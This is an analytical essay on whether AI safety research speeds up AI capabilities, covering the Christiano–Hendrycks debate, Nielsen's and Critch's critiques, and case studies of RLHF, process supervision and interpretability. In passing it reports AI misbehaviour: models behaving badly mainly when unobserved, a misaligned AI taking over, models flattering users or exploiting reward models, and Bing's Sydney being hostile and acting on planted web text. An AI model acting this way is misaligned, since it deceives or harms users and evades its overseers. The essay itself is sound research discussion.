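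*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks for supposedly different skills, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as well as benchmarks for the same skill did, so a single capabilities score looks reasonable. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. This suggests that the safety axis of Hendrycks and Mazeika's chart is much less reliable than its capability axis. That is a problem for the rule itself, because a method could improve on one test of a safety concept but not on another test of the same concept. A researcher should therefore use several tests before claiming that the balance between safety and capabilities improved.

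Desai and colleagues also confirmed that when BBQ is scored by accuracy, models' rankings on it are closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

### What a measurement on one model leaves out

Even a perfect pair of measurements describes only the models that the researchers tested. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that researchers should measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which is broader than whether it did so in the paper, but a team can only try the uses it thinks of. If someone else combines an idea from the paper with a larger model or a different training method, any gain will show up in that person's results.

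The undated online essay *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* describes how this might happen in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. A team publishes a result that happens to suggest a way to improve performance. Most of the field had regarded interpretability as an academic curiosity, but now many capabilities researchers take it up and find that it works better than their old methods. A test of the original model would not detect this effect, because the original paper did not itself improve performance.

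The essay distinguishes two ways interpretability could help these researchers. It might lead to small improvements in existing designs, such as better training settings, or to a new kind of model. The author guesses that most interpretability work is too slow for the quick trial and error behind small improvements, but reports another researcher's counterexample, that tools for visualising training often speed up this trial and error. The author is less sure about new kinds of model and admits to being far from an expert.

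It is also hard to say how much such a result would add. Researchers who turn to interpretability have less time for their previous work, which might have produced faster progress. Some apparent accelerations may therefore be slowdowns, according to the essay. An unchanged exam score is good evidence that a method doesn't make a given model more capable, but much weaker evidence about the idea's effects once other people have it.

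### Whether research divides into alignment and capabilities

More fundamentally, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful words for properties of an AI system but cause problems when people use them to sort research. Important discoveries tend to be useful in many areas. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also hold for everything on Earth, and Ngo expects a real advance in understanding neural networks to have similarly wide uses.

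He gives several examples from AI. RLHF makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out a task coherently. Scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems on work they can't fully check, can catch misbehaviour but could also produce better training data. Methods for extracting knowledge that is in a model but missing from its answers might help developers use it.

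Safety researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and better measurement can't settle that. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most existing research as useless or harmful, while a more optimistic colleague welcomes it. Ngo argues that most machine-learning research belongs in neither group, because it improves performance on some narrow application and won't generalise far.

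Hendrycks and Mazeika can answer part of Ngo's objection. Their test measures what a paper's method does to two sets of scores, so nobody has to decide which field the paper belongs to. A paper on RLHF and a paper on image recognition would go through the same procedure. The objection is stronger against the hope that researchers can tell in advance which projects will leave capabilities unchanged. *Safetywashing* is equally sceptical about intuition, but it concludes that researchers should measure more, whereas Ngo concludes that they should choose their work by other criteria.

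One of Ngo's two proposals is a focus on worst-case behaviour. Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance, but the misbehaviour that worries alignment researchers may be very rare and may appear mainly when a model predicts that it won't be caught. Ngo compares this with computer security, which in theory could be part of all good software engineering but in practice needs specialists.

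His other criterion is a scientific approach, particularly one that studies a model's cognition (what goes on inside it) as well as its behaviour. He compares today's machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists described how animals responded to rewards and avoided talk of mental states. He thinks behaviour alone won't reveal a model's aims, because two models with different aims might behave identically in every test.

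Ngo combines the criteria in a grid that runs from average-case engineering at one corner to worst-case research on cognition at the opposite corner. Scaling, or making models bigger and training them on more data, is his standard example of capabilities research. He puts agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, at the opposite corner from scaling, with RLHF and scalable oversight in between.

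The grid is more useful for choosing a research problem than for reviewing a finished idea, because a project's place on it depends on what the researchers are trying to understand. Someone else may still use their findings to build a stronger model. Ngo himself notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its work on agent foundations, kept research secret because it thought the work could advance capabilities.

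## Two opposing replies: accept some acceleration, or distrust practical alignment work

The rule that safety research should leave general capabilities unchanged has critics on both sides. Some think it rules out too much useful safety work, and would accept a little acceleration for the sake of that work. Others think the rule is too permissive, because a technique can make AI easier to sell without changing any benchmark scores.

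*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from the time of OpenAI's GPT-2, describes a rough consensus among safety researchers that they needn't worry much about their effect on capabilities. The best argument for this view was that somebody else would probably do the same work within six months. The author mostly agreed, but suspected that researchers believed it partly because they wanted to carry on with their projects and saw nobody else worrying. The author proposed that a few people spend up to two years studying the question thoroughly. Most of the debate since then has taken place in blog posts and their comments.

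### The case for accepting some acceleration

In an interview in early 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that people treat capabilities and alignment as separate directions when "they're almost the same thing", and said that progress on each had helped the other. In the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, two people argued over how much of this was true. They are almost certainly Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF, and Dan Hendrycks, since another participant credits the first with early work on human feedback and the second replies with passages from the 2022 paper that introduced the x-risk sheet.

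Christiano rejects the idea that making AI smarter makes it safer. He is most worried about systems that are trying to cause harm, so he cares about how safe a system is at a given level of capability. Weak systems would not kill everyone anyway, and reaching strong ones sooner doesn't make them any safer. He grants that a smarter system is less likely to start a war by misreading the strategic situation, but he thinks such accidents are a small part of the danger.

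He does agree with Altman that much of what makes AI safer also makes it more useful. He thinks researchers who refused to do any such work would give up realistic approaches to safety for a small delay in adoption. His main examples are RLHF and robustness. Companies can't use an unreliable model for many tasks, so making real models more robust also makes them more valuable. Making models more honest does too, because a model that confidently states falsehoods is hard to put into a product. Christiano expects machine learning to advance largely by solving problems that people already have, and he expects much useful safety work to do the same.

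Christiano compares two projects that take the same amount of labour. One produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress, and the other produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. Someone who cares only about the ratio of safety to capabilities has to choose the first. Christiano would choose the second, because he values a project at its safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration it causes, where *X* is the harm from each unit of acceleration. The projects are worth 1 and 10 − *X*, so the second is better whenever *X* is below 9.

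Hendrycks agrees that the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities. But he distinguishes, as ethicists do, between what makes an action right and what procedure people should use to decide. He argues that researchers estimating *X* for their own projects would be very uncertain, and that career concerns and competition would push them towards a low estimate. A rule they can check by measurement is safer, especially if the field grows to include many people who have thought less about the problem.

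Hendrycks also thinks the rule forbids less than Christiano supposes, because research can make a product more valuable without raising general capabilities. For example, the rule allows adversarial training of image classifiers because it doesn't raise their accuracy. He accepts that making AI seem safe can speed up deployment, but considers the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He says that someone determined to avoid any such effect couldn't even discuss existential risk, because that also draws attention and money to AI.

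So Christiano and Hendrycks disagree less about robustness than they seem to. Christiano calls the added commercial value an externality and accepts it, while Hendrycks doesn't count it. They disagree more about RLHF. Hendrycks blames an OpenAI alignment team for hastening ChatGPT, and Christiano blames the way OpenAI released it, free to the whole public. He says Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research with almost no publicity. He would rather people objected when a company deliberately creates hype than when safety research makes a product viable.

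Christiano defends only some kinds of acceleration. He is more sympathetic to the advice, which Hendrycks and Mazeika also give, to wait for more capable models instead of building them to study safety sooner. Building them raises capabilities on purpose, so the side effect is larger. Avoiding all externalities is different because the avoided work never becomes acceptable.

### Estimating the cost

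The AI safety company Conjecture thinks Christiano's side accepts acceleration too easily. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Conjecture argues that if unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards it is obviously bad, and anyone who wants to do so needs an overwhelming case. It also argues that people will keep finding plausible arguments for capabilities work because the work brings money and prestige, and that one group can act on such an argument without the others' consent. Even if each alignment researcher considers their own contribution to capabilities negligible, Conjecture warns, the contributions may add up.

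A comment in reply, which is probably also Christiano's, asks for numbers and offers a simple model with three of them:

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter uses 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- *B* is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
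- *C* is how much harm a month of faster capabilities does, compared with the good that a month of faster safety research does. He uses 10, because faster AI also takes time away from everything else that might reduce the risk.

Multiplying the three gives the harm from side effects as a share of the benefit of the safety work. Suppose *A* is 10%. In one year, all the safety researchers together produce 12 months of safety progress. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have supplied a tenth of that field's effort, or about 1.2 months of its progress. The side effects of their safety work advance capabilities by a tenth of that, or 0.12 months. A month of capabilities progress does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm equals 1.2 months of safety progress, or 10% of the benefit. If *A* is 1%, the harm falls to 1% of the benefit.

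The result depends heavily on *B*. The commenter says that many safety researchers seem to put it nearer 100%, and closer to 1,000% for what they regard as good alignment work. With *C* kept at 10, the cost as a share of the benefit is:

| | *B* = 10% | *B* = 100% | *B* = 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| *A* = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

If *B* were 100%, safety research would do as much harm as good. The commenter accepts that side effects would then be worth thinking about, and that they would be a major consideration in choosing projects if *B* were 1,000%. He considers the disagreement over *B* the most important one.

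He also thinks his first figures are too high. Setting *C* at 10 assumes that safety research is only a tenth of what reduces the risk, but in the model, only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer. He would put its share below 30%, with the rest coming from sources such as more computing power, experience with products and a larger trained workforce. That correction alone reduces a harm of 10% to less than 3%, and his own estimate is about 1%. If researchers stay away from 30% of safety topics to avoid side effects, they also crowd into the others, and he guesses that this is at least two to four times worse than doing 30% less of everything.

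The model accounts for Conjecture's point about contributions adding up, since it counts the side effects of all safety researchers together. Its inputs are guesses, though, and *C* can change. The commenter thinks *C* was much lower in the past, when the world was doing little to prepare, and will rise as governments and others start to respond. If *C* were 30 and *A* were 10%, safety research would do as much harm as good at a *B* of only about 33%. The estimate is also an average over the whole field, so it isn't much help in judging one unusually useful technique.

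### Whether small gains compound

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* graphs AI progress as a rising curve on which a small early push makes a lethal system arrive much sooner. A commenter replied that the "small" push in the graph equaled a third to a half of all the time remaining. He also pointed out that exponential growth doesn't turn a small head start into a larger one.

Suppose that capabilities double every year and a safety paper raises them by 5%. The rest of the field would have made the same gain in about 26 days, so every later milestone arrives about 26 days early, even though the gap in capability created by the paper keeps growing. The time gap stays constant under any pattern of growth in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability.

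Conjecture argued that a discovery might attract $2 billion of investment, which would be worth far more after ten years of growth at 20% a year. (It would be about $12.4 billion.) The example doesn't justify the graph, but it suggests a better argument, which is that a discovery's effect does build up over time if it makes the whole field grow faster. When the growth rate rises by 5%, a milestone that was ten years away arrives nearly six months early. A reviewer should therefore worry more about work that could bring new money or people into AI than about a one-off gain in performance.

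Christiano, however, argues that some of the lost time comes back. If researchers hold back an easy improvement, they leave a capability overhang, a gap between what existing systems could do and what people have got out of them. Someone is likely to close the gap later, and progress will then be faster and more abrupt. Using up easy improvements now therefore slows progress later, when he thinks time will be more valuable because the risks will be clearer and safety research more useful. In his example, a year of acceleration now brings dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because slower progress shortly before they arrive gives back the other half. If time in that later period is worth twice as much as time now, the loss and the gain cancel out.

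He doesn't claim that they actually cancel out. His best guess in 2023 was that faster progress had become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than it seems to people who ignore the later slowdown. Another participant objected that progress slows later only if someone would have closed the gap anyway and the impressive results don't lead companies to spend more. The second condition looks hard to meet, since impressive results are one of the main reasons to invest.

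### Advancing capabilities on purpose

Some safety researchers want to speed up particular capabilities deliberately, because AI systems that have them could help with safety. Greenblatt and Stastny, for example, want AI to be able to take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. They think this requires systems that are broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual problems, so they suggest developing these skills sooner while advancing general capabilities as little as possible. They acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

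Wei Dai has proposed improving the strategic competence of AI systems. Such a system might recognise that AI self-improvement is too dangerous for now and help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that this depends on the systems being aligned, because a misaligned one could use the same competence to take over. A project housed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, aims to measure and improve reasoning about questions that have no answer key, with philosophy as the standard example.

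A critic of these plans argued in 2026 that the skills AI systems lack for safety research are mostly the ones they lack for capabilities research too. They are unreliable on tasks where nobody can check the answer, and they reason badly about vague problems. Improving either would help both kinds of research. It might be possible to improve AI systems at philosophy alone, but training on a narrow skill has often had wider effects. Models trained on logic puzzles have got better at unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to draw out careful reasoning, but it helped lead to companies' later reasoning models. The critic would reconsider if someone showed a narrow capability that improved without any general mechanism behind it.

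Faster progress would also hurt safety work that mainly needs time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify who is using how much computing power. More capable AI may not make up for the lost time. AI companies will have the best models and the most computing power, so if models become good at lobbying, the companies will have an advantage over campaigners when they lobby against a pause.

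A model that is very good at alignment research would be of limited use if nobody could trust its results. The critic expects trust to be a bigger obstacle than research skill, because current models still flatter users and depart from the behaviour their developers want, while research skill may come with general progress. If so, direct work on alignment helps the handover at least as much as improving models' research skill does, and carries less risk.

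Supporters sometimes reply that a small safety team could hardly affect an industry that spends billions on the same thing. The critic finds this hard to reconcile with the supporters' other beliefs. If a small team can easily improve conceptual reasoning, and the skill is useful for AI research in general, then the industry has missed something valuable and the team would be giving it to them. If the industry hasn't missed anything, the team will probably fail. The critic is unsure whether the strategy does net harm, but wants its supporters to have their ideas publicly red-teamed, unless publishing an idea is itself dangerous. The critic also wants them to decide in advance how they will handle risky findings.

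The behavior of language models so far supports the critic's position better than the opposing one. The case for deliberate acceleration is strongest when the skill helps people check a model's work, because improving it helps people judge whether to trust the model as well as making the model more capable.

### Why practical alignment work may bring the danger closer

Practical alignment work makes today's models better at following instructions and preferences. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calls it "extremely accelerationist". He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI little coverage if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 for posting racist messages. He argues that alignment techniques made the technology attractive to customers, usable as a base for other products, profitable for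 investors and acceptable to governments. He compares them to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. Without that mechanism there would be no nuclear threat, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

This argument doesn't depend on exam scores. If two models were equally capable, the one that behaved well would still attract more money, which would pay for the next, more capable model.

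In 2023, Nielsen described a dilemma for anyone who takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, though he didn't tell people to stop practical alignment work. Such work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but it may also hasten a bad outcome while improving the odds only very slightly.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more critical. He defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as systems that outperform people in most domains. He thinks the power these systems confer, whoever holds it, is a deeper danger than the loss of control that many alignment researchers fear. He draws on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that there may be a cheap, undiscovered technology that could end humanity. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin" and gives engineered viruses as a possible example. If such recipes exist, an ASI that obeys its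 owners could find them as easily as one that doesn't.

He doubts that alignment can keep this knowledge out of reach, because other people can use the same techniques to build models with fewer limits or remove the limits from existing ones. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. This is good evidence about models with public weights. It is weaker evidence about models that a company keeps on its own servers, although a rival could still build an unrestricted one.

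Nielsen describes alignment as a kind of safety that the market supplies. AI companies pay for it because customers and governments won't accept badly behaved products. The market supplies too little of other protections, such as screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences or stopping the spread of easy ways to make weapons. He therefore suggests people ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always the better contribution. He also believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

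The point about markets also works against him to some extent. If companies will pay for alignment anyway, one more researcher adds little acceleration.

Readers have raised two further objections. The first is that AI could kill everyone without a recipe for ruin. If companies put AI in charge of ordinary robots and infrastructure, the systems might one day act together and cut people off from basic necessities. Alignment would address that danger directly. Nielsen accepts that loss of control could happen but denies that it is the central question. The second objection is that people could align an ASI not to develop dangerous technology. This might work for a single system, but Nielsen expects many, built by armed forces and others with different ideas of what alignment means.

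He raises a third objection himself. Someone in 5000 BCE might have thought that giving each person a thousand times more destructive power would ruin the world, but laws and institutions improved enough to cope. He replies that nobody should assume they will improve fast enough this time. His reply is fair, but it makes his conclusion depend on a forecast about governments, which is at least as uncertain as any forecast about AI.

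### Critch on who will use the work

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, even one in safety or alignment, because whether it helps depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient model will help its user build an unsafe AGI if asked, and a truthful one will answer the questions that come up along the way. Interpretability tools speed up development by showing developers what they are building. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always bring AGI closer, because companies immediately use them to ship products and improve their own tools.

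However, he doesn't think faster progress is always bad. AGI that arrives late may have so much computing power available that it can grow abruptly, so an earlier arrival might be safer. He was also glad that OpenAI made GPT-4 public so quickly, because this helped people understand what was happening. So he wants researchers to stop equating "safety" with "slower" and to work out explicitly how people will use their results.

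His advice changes what a reviewer should write under item 10. Suppose a team develops a tool for detecting deception in models. A regulator could use it to hold back a dangerous system, and a company racing its competitors could use it to fix its product faster. The tool would produce the same measurements on the model in both cases. The reviewer should say which user is likely to get the tool first and whether the team could influence that, for instance by offering it to evaluators before publishing. Critch admits he has no simple method for forecasting this.

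Some people distrust any argument that a good thing is harmful because others will respond badly to it, since one can make such an argument against almost anything. They consider capabilities research worse than safety research because it directly involves building something dangerous. But a powerful model also does harm through other people's decisions, such as deploying it before anyone has solved its safety problems. The difference seems to be one of degree, so a reviewer should trust a forecast less the more it depends on other people's decisions.

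### The facts in dispute

Christiano and Nielsen both accept that practical alignment work makes AI more useful and speeds up its development somewhat. They disagree first about how much. Christiano's estimates depend on safety researchers being a small share of the field and not trying to advance capabilities. He thinks that even if they made up 10% of researchers and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Nielsen is thinking of the investment that follows when a product becomes acceptable. That investment isn't limited by the number of safety researchers, because a few people could remove the obstacle that was keeping billions of dollars out.

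This matters for the correction that lowered the estimated harm to about 1%. That correction was based on the assumption that most acceleration comes from things other than capabilities research, such as computing power and experience with products. If alignment work is what persuades investors to pay for the computers and customers to use the products, it affects these other sources of acceleration too, and *B* could be well above 100%. The two sides could settle part of this by finding out how much past spending on AI came earlier because of alignment techniques.

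They also disagree about the size of the benefit. The commenter who proposed the model suspects that many people who call alignment work harmful really think it doesn't deliver safety, and says they should argue about that instead. But how much safety the work delivers affects whether it is harmful overall. If only a fraction *s* of the supposed safety benefit is real, the harm as a share of the real benefit becomes *A* × *B* × *C* ÷ *s*. With *A* and *B* at 10% and *C* at 10, the harm outweighs the benefit if *s* is below 10%. Someone who thinks today's techniques will fail on much more capable systems could therefore accept all of the commenter's figures and still reach Nielsen's conclusion.

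That fraction depends partly on what the main danger is. If it is that AI systems escape control, methods that keep them under control are worth a good deal of acceleration, provided they also work on stronger systems. If it is what people will do with the power AI gives them, the same methods help much less, and what matters is whether a recipe for ruin exists and how cheaply people can remove a model's safeguards. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists, and the evidence on removing safeguards is mostly about open models.

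Finally, the two sides compare alignment work with different alternatives. The *A*, *B*, *C* model compares its benefits with its side effects, so a 10% downside shows only that the work is better than doing nothing. Nielsen asks whether the same person could do more good in governance or defence. To answer him, a supporter of practical alignment work would have to show that, even after subtracting the risk added by acceleration, it reduces risk more than those alternatives do.

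## Whether safety research has sped up AI capabilities

Some of the debated effects have already happened, so people can check the predictions against the record. Those who say safety research has sped up capabilities usually cite RLHF. Some also cite interpretability or process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning. AI agents that do safety research on their own may become another example.

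It is fairly easy to find out who adopted each technique, but harder to judge its replaceability, meaning the chance that someone else would have produced the same result at about the same time.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF began as a step towards more ambitious alignment methods. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) explains that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. More advanced proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same techniques. When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would move on to the harder problems.

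To apply RLHF to a language model, developers usually start by having people write good answers to sample requests and training the model to imitate those answers. Raters then compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the language model answers new requests, and training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

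OpenAI published the best-known result in 2022. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model had no more knowledge than GPT-3 but was better at doing what people asked, so the gain was in usefulness rather than general capabilities. The result doesn't show how much of that gain came from the ratings, because InstructGPT had also learned from the written answers.

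OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November. In his essay two months later, Christiano argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to patch obvious problems. He thought RLHF would matter more over time, but that someone else would have developed it by then.

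In a footnote, Christiano also made what he calls a wild guess about his own effect. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. They cover his part in both RLHF and training early language models.

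His main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought this estimate was far too low. He regarded RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He considered these effects equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved the underlying model a good deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, when few people realised how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

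Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they compared figures. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, but thought it would bring AGI forward by only a week or two. The critic thought this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending, and thought it possible that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

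| Who estimated it | What would not have happened | Delay to powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The critic credits RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share about 4–8 weeks or more, though still months at most. But both men were writing soon after ChatGPT came out, when nobody could know how long the investment boom would last. Another participant thought the investment figures were inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion in total, in which case an extra $10 billion would be a much larger share.

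### What companies would have done without RLHF

The estimates depend on how well a chatbot would have worked without RLHF. Christiano cited comparisons he had seen between two versions of OpenAI's model, text-davinci-002, which had learned from examples, and text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. They showed a real but modest difference on similar tasks. Another participant objected that ordinary tests don't show what happens when thousands of hostile users try to make a chatbot misbehave, and that a large company may care more about that than about a few points of accuracy.

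In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and was openly hostile to some users. One commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. The critic called the result "economically unviable" and took it as evidence that developers had no adequate substitute for RLHF.

This is better evidence than either side had in January, but it rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model. Sydney could also search the web, and some users deliberately put text online for it to find and act on, so part of its trouble may have come from that feature. A careful company could probably have made a usable chatbot from examples alone, though it might have taken longer and had more embarrassing failures.

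It is also unclear whether others would have developed RLHF soon. One participant thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway and produced RLHF or something just as good. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system at the time except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from the same group at OpenAI. That suggests a real head start, but it doesn't show how long rivals would have needed once they wanted their own chatbot.

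The same participant who mentioned Schulman thought RLHF was the wrong thing to blame. He found it more worrying that people motivated by safety had helped train language models in the first place. Christiano's history of the project gives this some support, because the team that first applied RLHF to language models had to build a lot of infrastructure for training them while OpenAI was developing GPT-2.

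Few people noticed a later effect in 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that improved at mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning. The training method, GRPO, simplifies an older algorithm, PPO. DeepSeek writes that PPO is widely used in the reinforcement-learning stage of language models, and cites the InstructGPT paper. With GRPO, a model writes 16 answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

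PPO came from general research on reinforcement learning, so safety researchers don't deserve credit or blame for it. But through RLHF, they were among the first to make reinforcement learning work on large language models, and companies now use reinforcement learning to make models reason better. Someone would surely have tried this without RLHF for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but RLHF may have made it easier to start.

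DeepSeek also trained reward models on 66,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 answers that it labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness preferences came from another DeepSeek model instead of human raters. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because the model started to exploit them if training went on longer. Safety training also made the model refuse some questions, and its score on a Chinese test of facts fell from over 70% to 63.7%.

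RLHF is therefore the strongest case of spillover. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an online list of projects that advance both goals, calls it the most prominent example of alignment work that improves capabilities. The list doesn't measure the effect, but it tells capabilities researchers that alignment work can enable them to launch products. On the evidence so far, RLHF clearly made models easier to sell and probably brought some investment forward by weeks or months. The evidence that it made models more intelligent is much weaker.

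### Process supervision

Developers can reward a model for getting the right answer (outcome supervision) or for taking the right steps (process supervision). A model trained only with outcome supervision may be rewarded for bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. Process supervision should make a model's reasoning easier for people to follow and reward it for reasoning in ways they approve of.

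In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared reward models trained on feedback about each step of a solution with reward models trained on feedback about only the final answer. They asked people to label each step in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels. They then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step lowers the score of an otherwise good solution. For example, a solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41.

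To test the reward models, the team had a fixed language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and had each reward model choose one. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It also did better than the outcome-supervised model on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing a correct solution for 72.9% of them compared with 63.8%. The two models had learned from different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference.

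Lightman and colleagues said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They expected this to encourage companies to adopt it. Under the x-risk sheet, the same result counts as a capabilities externality. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) treats process supervision as a capability enhancement and gives its gain over outcome supervision as about 8%.

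Other researchers quickly took up the idea and found a way to avoid its main expense, human labeling. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects, including OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd, that label steps automatically. A program has the model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. If it rarely does, the step was probably bad. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a later system, rStar-Math, which uses rewards for individual steps to search for promising lines of reasoning.

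DeepSeek also tried process supervision and reported it under "Unsuccessful Attempts", giving three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the reward model, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek found step-level rewards useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that other developers might still make them work.

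DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, with outcome supervision, the method that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had argued against. Simple rules rewarded correct final answers and the right format. The model's average score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems that the OpenAI team had set aside for testing. MATH-500 has become a standard test, so the safety paper did incidentally give capabilities researchers a benchmark, but another sample of problems would have served them just as well.

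Later results on search are also discouraging. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that using a step-level reward model to guide the search for a solution worked no better than writing several complete solutions and choosing the best, and took much more compute. The reward model also became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

It is unclear how OpenAI used process supervision, if at all, to develop its reasoning model o1. The company had the labels, reward models and staff to do so, and Lightman and colleagues wrote that using reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes the solutions was "a natural next step". If OpenAI took that step and it worked, DeepSeek's failure is only weak evidence about the total effect of process supervision on capabilities.

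Still, others would very likely have developed process supervision without Lightman and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues had already compared process and outcome supervision in 2022, on easier problems, and found similar final performance. Researchers had been training models to check final answers since at least 2021. Because of Lightman and colleagues, better checking of mathematical solutions probably arrived some months earlier. The public record doesn't show that the reasoning models that followed also arrived earlier because of their work.

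### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

The usual example for interpretability starts with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in detail in 2022. An induction head is a small part of a transformer, the standard design for language models. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow again. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head helps the model predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears.

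In December of that year, another team proposed H3 (short for Hungry Hungry Hippos), an architecture that uses state space models, which process text in order and keep a running summary of it. A transformer compares each word with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. State space models need less computation but had been bad at recalling particular words. The H3 team used small tests based on induction heads to find and reduce this weakness. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had so far been mostly theoretical. It notes that interpretability work inspired H3 and that H3 can handle longer texts than transformers.

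The link is real, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Researchers had tested neural networks on recalling earlier items long before anyone described induction heads, so the H3 team might have found the same weakness without interpretability research.

A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that other authors have also credited interpretability for new techniques, but that none of these techniques is known to have improved the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. Attempts to build extra structure into neural networks usually work less well than larger models and more data. But the commenter warns that a single success could matter a great deal, and that it would be hard to predict from a record with so few successes. In his exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks also said he couldn't name a leading model that interpretability had made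 more accurate.

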